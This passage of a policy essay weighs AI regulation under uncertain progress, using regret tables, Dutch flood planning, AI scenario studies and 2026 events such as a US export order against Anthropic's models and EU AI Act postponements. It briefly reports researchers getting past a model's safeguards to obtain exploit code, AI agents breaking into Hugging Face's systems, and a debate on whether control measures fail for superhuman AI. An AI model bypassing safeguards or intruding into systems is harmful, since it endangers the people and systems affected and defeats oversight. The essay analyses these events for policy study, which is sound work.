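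The method also encourages analysts to build adjustments into a policy. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions cuts going but stops them from becoming too expensive. A licensing law could similarly loosen its requirements if several years of tests found no dangerous abilities. If that cut the loss from licensing in the slow scenario from 30 to 15 and changed nothing else, licensing's largest regret would also fall to 15. Licensing would then beat even trigger rules that fire on time. This assumes that officials would loosen the law, and that they wouldn't do so just before progress sped up.

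### How the Dutch plan for the sea

In 1953 the North Sea flooded the southwest of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The Dutch began strengthening their dikes and building dams and storm surge barriers immediately afterwards, and the work took about half a century, according to ClimateChangePost. If planners working on the next set of defenses waited until they knew how far the sea would rise, it would be too late to build them.

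*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to plan for an uncertain future and used it to draw up a long-term water plan for the Rhine Delta. Planners set a long-term goal, commit to a few actions now, and map out which actions could follow. They also choose signposts, measurements they will use to decide when to move to the next action.

For example, suppose a barrier can protect a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimeters, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimeter a year, work on the replacement has to start when it has risen by 30 centimeters. If it rises by 2 centimeters a year, work has to start at 10 centimeters. The planners don't know which year that will be, but they know what to measure and what to do next. They can also keep the land for the new barrier free of houses, which costs little now,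 while removing houses later would be very expensive.

The main difference from a single trigger rule is that planners think about the whole sequence. A pathway for AI might start with reporting, move to outside tests before companies use a model internally, and end with licensing. Planners would have to work out what each later step needs, such as trained inspectors and secure places for them to work, and start preparing it before the signpost appears.

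Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) applied both robust decision making and adaptive pathways to a hypothetical case based on a stretch of river in the Rhine Delta. The two methods work well together because robust decision making helps planners find the conditions in which a plan fails, and adaptive pathways give them alternatives to switch to when those conditions approach.

However, the sea is easier to plan for than AI. It rises by millimeters a year, tide gauges measure it directly, and everyone agrees on what a flood is. A public authority also owns the Dutch dikes. A government using the same method for AI would depend on private companies for many of its measurements.

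### Scenario studies of AI

Several organizations have begun to test AI policy against scenarios, though none has gone as far as the Dutch. The OECD scenarios mentioned earlier come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four.

| Scenario | What the best AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help |
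| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in mental work and pursues broad goals on its own |

The experts consulted for the paper mostly expected something like the second or third scenario, but all of them considered a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues advise policymakers to consider the full range. They provide a good set of scenarios but don't test any particular policy against them, so lawmakers have to do that themselves.

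The scenarios for 2030 use evidence up to October 2025, and later progress has already ruled out part of their range. AI has since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, so its abilities in 2030 can't still be at the level of autumn 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the one the scenarios describe.

The British government has also had trouble keeping its scenarios up to date. In 2023 it wrote a set of AI scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025 and replaced 14 months later with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In the new set, progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and speeds up sharply in one. None assumes any action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy of their own and consider how it would perform in each. The office gives no probabilities either, but it expects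 AI's abilities to keep increasing.

Xavier proposes a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies that should remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. A tax office that used AI to choose which returns to inspect, for example, would first rate that use by the kind of harm it could do and how easily staff could reverse a mistake. It would keep logs, let staff overrule the system, and suspend the system automatically if errors matched a pattern defined in advance. Every three or six months it would review incidents, near misses and changes to the model. Most of this is sensible administration at any speed of progress. The framework is weakest if progress is rapid, because several generations of AI could appear in the six months between reviews. Xavier acknowledges that he hasn't tested it.

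The most detailed recommendations come from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. For *AI Preparedness*, seven CFG staff scored more than 40 policies for Europe on their urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance in five scenarios. The scenarios are a plateau, dominance by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, international cooperation, and a takeoff in which AI automates its own development.

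CFG kept 20 policies. The most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and funding basic research on AI safety. CFG considers government expertise critical in a takeoff or an arms race, when officials have to judge risks quickly, and still useful in a plateau, when they mainly have to manage how people use AI. It also wants finance ministries to plan for lost wage tax revenue. This planning matters most in a takeoff and least in a plateau, but CFG argues that governments should do it while labor markets are stable.

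CFG's staff asked whether each policy would help in each scenario, which is easier than estimating regret. A policy that did a little good in every scenario could pass their test even if the same money would have prevented far more harm if spent elsewhere. They also looked for policies that reinforce one another, and CFG warns governments against adopting only a few of them. This interdependence makes the package less robust in one respect, because a government that could afford only half of it might get much less than half the benefit.

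One of CFG's suggestions shows how every scenario can share the same unnoticed assumption. It recommends that the EU consider raising the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations as the leading models use more computation. If the EU had raised it to 10^26, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it.

### What *AI 2027* and its critics agree on

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, disagree sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's long-term future. In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, brought the five together and drafted a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the others rewrote and edited. Asterisk published it on 12 November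 2025.

The group looked for measures that made sense to both sides, rather than settling on a view halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor have discussed why such a middle ground is hard to find. The table lists the main measures, with reasons drawn partly from the article and partly from the two accounts of AI.

| Measure | If AI spreads slowly | If AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety measures, and outsiders audit models during and after training | Buyers and regulators learn which products are reliable | Outsiders learn about dangerous abilities before release |
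| Legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers | People report ordinary faults and broken promises | Staff can warn the public about models that nobody outside has seen |
| Technical experts in government | Public bodies buy and regulate AI more competently | Officials can understand a warning and act on it |
| No autonomous control over critical systems by current AI | An unreliable system can't shut down a data center by mistake | A system with the wrong goals has less power to misuse |
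| Research on alignment, meaning how to make AI act as people intend | Products behave more predictably | People have a better chance of keeping control |
| A watch for rapid progress in secret | The public gets better information about AI | Governments find out before a company or country gets far ahead |

Governments would have little reason to regret most of these measures in the slow scenario, because the measures cost little and are useful for other reasons. For example, if a government hired 50 AI experts and progress then stalled, those experts could still help it buy software.

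The ban on autonomous control is different because its disadvantages grow as AI becomes more reliable. A hospital or power company loses little by keeping AI out of its most important decisions while the AI makes strange mistakes, but it could lose a lot once the AI does better than its staff. *AI 2027* says it may eventually make sense to hand over important decisions if developers can rigorously show that the systems are safe.

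The measures have held up better than the forecasts in the same article. All its authors expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That was wrong, at least in mathematics, by September 2026, when OpenAI presented its model's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. But nothing that happened in 2026 made audits or government expertise look like a mistake, and METR's study of Anthropic gave both sides more reason to want information about unreleased models.

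The agreement is among a handful of people, who can't speak for everyone. It doesn't include the companies that would have to disclose more, and Anthropic's defense of its redactions to METR's report shows where those companies might resist.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

The weakness of all these methods is that someone has to choose the scenarios. Under minimax regret, even a very unlikely scenario can decide the result if it is on the list, but a scenario left off the list has no influence. For example, a lawmaker who thought the results of 2026 had ruled out slow progress might remove that column from the earlier table. The largest regret from licensing would then fall from 30 to 10, while the largest regret from trigger rules would stay at 20, so licensing would become the minimax-regret choice.

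Even a policy that nobody wants can change the answer. Add a ban on powerful models that loses 60 if progress is slow, 40 if it is moderate and nothing if it is rapid. The best result in the rapid scenario is now 0 instead of 20, so everything else looks worse there:

| Policy | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| License now | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
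| Trigger rules | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ban | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The ban has high regret and loses, but adding it to the list moves licensing ahead of trigger rules, even though neither of those options has changed. Someone who wanted licensing could therefore get it by adding the right unpopular option.

Even carefully made lists leave room for this kind of influence. CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Its staff then discarded any of the 512 possible combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG says it did this because futures with misuse matter more for policy, not because futures without it are unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but the resulting list is a poor test of a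 restriction on open models because it omits the futures where the restriction does the least good. For its original set, the Government Office for Science cut 32 combinations to 13 and then asked experts to vote for the best five.

Robust decision making is partly a response to this problem, since an analyst who tests a policy under thousands of combinations has less need to pick a few in advance. But the test requires a model that connects AI's abilities to their effects on jobs, security and growth. Water planners have good models of rivers, whereas results from economists' models of AI range from almost no extra growth to explosive growth. The analyst would therefore have to run the test with several models that contradict one another.

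A simpler remedy is to let a policy's opponents add the scenario in which they expect it to fail, and to publish the results with and without that scenario. If the same policy performs best both times, its opponents have less to argue about. Forecasters who use probabilities face the same problem, because they also have to decide which possibilities to consider, and in effect assign the rest a probability of zero.

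### Measures too weak for the worst case

People who fear a catastrophe complain instead that measures acceptable to everyone may do too little when it matters most. None of the measures in the joint article would limit how fast AI advances. An audit can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the power to stop it. CFG says it favored robust and politically feasible policies over ones that suit a single scenario or face strong opposition, and an emergency halt would probably have both of those drawbacks.

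The two sides of the joint article disagree about ways of controlling AI other than alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls, such as limits on what a system may do, will help to manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree for weaker systems, but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that control without alignment is enough and that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't yet immediate.

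The complaint is right about policies chosen by consensus, but not about those chosen by minimax regret. Suppose a government adopts only the measures in the joint article, and that these lose 2 if progress is slow, 15 if it is moderate and 75 if it is rapid. In the original table, their largest regret would be 75 − 20 = 55. That is better than waiting, but much worse than licensing or trigger rules that fire on time. A lawmaker who calculated the regrets would see that the package was too weak, even though nobody objected to anything in it.

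Such measures prevent little harm by themselves, but they can still be very valuable when they make a stronger policy work. Suppose that triggers fire late unless there are good reporting and audits, which add 2 to the loss in every scenario. Trigger rules with this support would lose 7, 12 and 42 in the three scenarios. Their largest regret would be 22, compared with 60 for triggers that fire late and 30 for licensing.

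Minimax regret has the opposite problem if the worst case is bad enough. Suppose that rapid progress could cause a disaster, and that the losses in that scenario are 10,000 for waiting, 5,000 for trigger rules and 1,000 for licensing. Minimax regret then favors licensing by a wide margin, and would do so even if the chance of rapid progress were one in a billion, because it ignores probability. A lawmaker who found that absurd could ask, as in robust decision making, how likely rapid progress would have to be for licensing to be the better choice. With these losses, licensing is better than trigger rules on average once the chance exceeds about 0.6%. Many experts would accept that the chance is at least that high, so the debate would shift to whether licensing could really prevent 4,000 more in losses than trigger rules.

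## Whether warnings come in time and whether early rules can be undone

In the regret table, trigger rules were the best policy if the triggers fired on time and a poor one if they fired late. Licensing did better than trigger rules in both cases if officials could loosen it after several years of reassuring tests. The choice between the four positions therefore depends heavily on how quickly governments respond to a warning and whether they give up a rule that proves unnecessary. Unlike the arrival date of AGI, both can be checked against events. For example, in 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI law, and a US order took two leading AI models offline for more than two weeks.

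### How long laws take to bite

The EU has postponed the AI Act's strict duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, it has postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The first new date is more than six and a half years after the Commission's draft, and the second is more than seven.

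Legislators caused only part of this delay. Harmonised standards spell out a law's requirements in technical detail, and the EU presumes that a company following them complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which changed the dates, also cites delays in setting up national authorities as a cause. So even a government that foresees a problem and passes a law in time may be unable to apply it when the problem arrives.

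The proposals in the US Congress might move faster, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. AI can change a great deal in that time. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study of the longest software tasks that AI completes half the time. In human working time, the length rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours that August. Tripling in seven months means doubling about every 4.4 months. If an ability doubles every four months, in 18 months it grows by a factor of

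2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

An AI that could handle two-hour tasks when a law passed would handle 45-hour tasks, longer than a normal working week, by the time the law took effect. The table shows the same calculation for other delays.

| Delay | Length | Growth if the ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 to the US order against it | 3 days | 2% | Under 1% |
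| Longest review under the US government's voluntary scheme | 30 days | 19% | 6% |
| EU postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 16-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months | 23-fold | 2.8-fold |

How early a warning has to come depends on how fast AI's abilities grow. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every year, officials have to start when it reaches about a third of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, they have to start at about one twenty-third of that level. However, longer tasks are not the same as greater danger, and nobody knows how long the doubling will continue.

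A model with 4% of a dangerous ability would alarm few people. A trigger set that low would fire for many harmless models, so in practice it would hardly differ from a rule that applied immediately. Supporters of trigger rules therefore need to have the powers, standards and inspectors ready, as in the Dutch pathways, so that only the decision to use them remains.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments can act within days when they already have a power they can use. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and,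 in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, even if that person worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

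The order did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

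The company that ran these tests has a stake in the results, and outsiders had little to compare them with. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted three days after the order that almost everything known about it was secondhand. One report suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this concern.

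The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly with transfers of goods and technology in mind. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

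The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners to use Mythos again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

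The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

OpenAI went through a gentler version of this process. An executive order of 2 June had let developers voluntarily offer a powerful model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing center ran the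 review and that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks. By 9 July the model was available to everyone.

### Why the response was fast

Three days is quick compared with the pace of AI progress, but the speed depended on circumstances that a more dangerous case might lack. Fable was already on sale, so another company's researchers could examine it. The government also wanted to cut off foreign users, which it could try to do by interpreting an existing law broadly. An export order does not stop American employees from using a model to build its successor, and supporters of pacing consider that use one of the greatest dangers.

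The order was also crude, because it shut down a product worldwide over a flaw that the company fixed in about two weeks. A regulator with written standards might have asked for the fix first or given good reasons for an immediate shutdown.

Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A government could choose a level on the scale at which it would act, but it would then depend on severity levels that the companies had defined themselves.

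### When experts expected governments to act

LEAP's panel had expected governments to move slowly. In the survey that closed two days before the order, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

The Forecasting Research Institute summarized the reasons on each side. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back a Mythos model as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also pointed to Article 93 of the AI Act, which took effect in August 2026 and lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' own restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not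 whether a company may release it.

Both sides could cite events from the following weeks. The order against Anthropic did not count because the models had already been released. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because OpenAI delayed its public release at the government's request, without a formal restriction. The institute said it would monitor whether events around that model met its criteria. If a request counts, the restriction came about four years before the median forecast date of 2030. But governments could also control releases through requests for years without resolving the forecast question, if only orders count. Lawmakers therefore can't infer from the 2030 date that officials will leave releases alone until then.

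### Who would see the warning

Officials can't respond to an ability they don't know about. Before Fable's release, American and British government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, yet Amazon's report led to the order. The public evidence doesn't show whether the testers had missed something important or had seen similar behavior and judged it minor, but access to a model doesn't guarantee that everyone will agree on what counts as a warning.

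After the episode, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to assign technical staff to help with the tests and to share its threat reports with those partners before publishing them. These promises are voluntary. They mainly concern testing before a broad release, so, like the MONITOR Act's licensing, they may miss what a company does with a model internally.

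METR studied unreleased models at Anthropic, but only because the company let it in, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. Evaluators who worked inside a company permanently, as Amodei has proposed, could follow a model during training and might notice a new ability within days instead of months. But an evaluator bound to keep the company's secrets can't warn anyone without a rule on whom to tell and when. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would have an advantage here because they would work for the officials who could act.

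Most countries have no evaluators inside the leading companies and rely on published assessments. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, was meant to give governments such an assessment once a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that AI was changing too fast for annual reports, so they added a shorter update before the next one. In January, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. By the time of the update, all major developers were using reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. During 2025, the best models' success rate at writing working exploits for real software vulnerabilities on the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%.

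An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual reports and almost threefold between half-yearly ones, so interim updates help a good deal. They still depend on what researchers and companies have disclosed. A government can learn from them that a trend has sped up, but it can't learn about a model that its developer has kept secret.

The best way to test whether warnings come in time would be to record, for each dangerous ability, when officials first learned of it and when someone first used it to do serious harm. If evaluators find such abilities in unreleased models and safeguards are ready before release, trigger rules will have worked as their supporters hope. If officials keep learning of them from attacks, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the case for setting limits in advance becomes stronger.

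In a third pattern, which would favor Kapoor and Narayanan, dangerous abilities would appear in public models, but hospitals and software companies would repair their systems before attackers did much damage. Governments would then have less need to restrict models at all. Nobody can collect these dates reliably without incident reports and access to companies, so the measures that *AI 2027* and its critics both support can help settle the argument as well as reduce harm.

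### How much the chance of repeal matters

The earlier example of a licensing system shows why it matters whether governments drop rules they no longer need. Acting now was worth €10 billion on average if the government could never drop the system, and €27.5 billion if it could drop it after a year. If q is the chance that it would actually drop an unnecessary system, acting now is worth

10 + 17.5q billion euros

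When the harm from AI was irreversible, waiting a year was worth €12.5 billion, so acting now is better if q, the chance that governments will repeal early rules, exceeds 14%. When the harm was reversible, waiting was worth €25 billion, and acting now is better only if q exceeds 86%. Someone who fears a permanent catastrophe can therefore support early rules even if they think repeal is unlikely, while someone mainly worried about ordinary harms would have to think it very likely.

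Sunset clauses are supposed to make early rules easier to undo, but they had very different results in two well-known American laws. In the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020. The federal assault weapons ban, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired in 2004.

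The difference was probably largely due to who wanted each law to continue. Investigators used the surveillance powers and wanted to keep them, and few politicians would have wanted to explain an attack that came after the powers expired. Opponents of the weapons ban were well organized and only had to block its renewal. An AI licensing law would attract both kinds of pressure, from security agencies that had come to rely on it and from companies with a lot of money to spend opposing it. Two laws are far too few to estimate q, but they show that a sunset clause doesn't ensure that legislators will decide based on the evidence.

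### What the EU loosened

Recent AI rules have been easy to loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the law doing so entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The postponement took about eight months, whereas the AI Act itself took more than three years. In the United States, the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's AI order. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that it also declined to enforce a January 2025 rule that extended export controls to the files of AI models.

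However, the EU changed the dates much more than the requirements. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The law does ease some duties. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, and companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. But a company that objected to the main high-risk requirements in 2025 will still have to meet most of them, only later.

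The delay to the high-risk duties shows that EU legislators can postpone a rule that is awkward to apply, but not that they would repeal one because a danger failed to appear. They acted because standards and authorities were not ready, not because evidence had shown the duties to be unnecessary. The duties can't provide evidence about repeal until they have been in force for some time.

The same law also tightened the AI Act by banning AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems that can foreseeably produce such material if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, a year before the postponed high-risk duties. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments can respond to a harm once it is visible, though the response came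 only after such apps had spread and hurt people.

A postponement can have permanent effects too. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have separate rules. A company that starts selling a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the new requirements. The 16-month postponement gives companies more time to bring systems to market before the duties begin.

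The Commission originally proposed something close to a trigger rule, in which the duties would start once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan for. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to let the duties take effect before companies know how to meet them, or postpone them a second time.

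### What outlasted the June order

The Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic after 18 days, which seems to show that a government can undo an early intervention quickly, but some of the effects lasted longer. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose Canadian programmers lost access to the models, sued the government, arguing that AI moves so fast that a company can never catch up after a suspension (the lawsuit is quoted in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). The company had an obvious reason to stress the damage, but even a short order may do harm that lifting it doesn't repair.

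*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once the government had withdrawn the order. The lawsuit therefore never tested whether the department had the power it claimed, and officials could claim it again. Hoefer warns that such one-off decisions can add up to something like a rule before anyone has debated it.

Anthropic's promises about future releases also outlasted the order. OpenAI said that this degree of government access should not become permanent, but the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* predicted that government involvement would be normal for future releases by the leading companies. This partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that emergency powers persist. However, the practice that persisted was not based on a statute, so it had no expiry date, published standard or clear route of appeal.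 Legislators may find a formal licensing system easier to end than companies' informal habit of asking officials for permission.

Failing to act can also be irreversible. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and identifies the spread of hardware and continued improvement in methods as likely causes. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty in a few months, but it would have much more trouble recovering chips that companies had already shipped to many countries, or suppressing a cheaper training method that researchers already knew.

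The EU's next deadline, in December 2027, will provide better evidence about q. If the duties start on time and legislators later drop those that prove useless, early rules will look correctable, which would strengthen the case for preparing for the fastest plausible path. If the EU postpones the duties again, early rules will look easy to undo, but lawmakers should also expect less protection from them. Both C and S in the break-even formula would then be smaller.

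If US officials keep reviewing every model even after a long run of harmless releases, the case for relying on resilience instead of new powers will be stronger. If they relax the reviews when tests find little and tighten them when tests find something, that would favor trigger rules, which need officials to respond to the evidence in both ways. Whether officials will relax rules matters least for reporting duties and government expertise, because these do little damage if they outlast their purpose.
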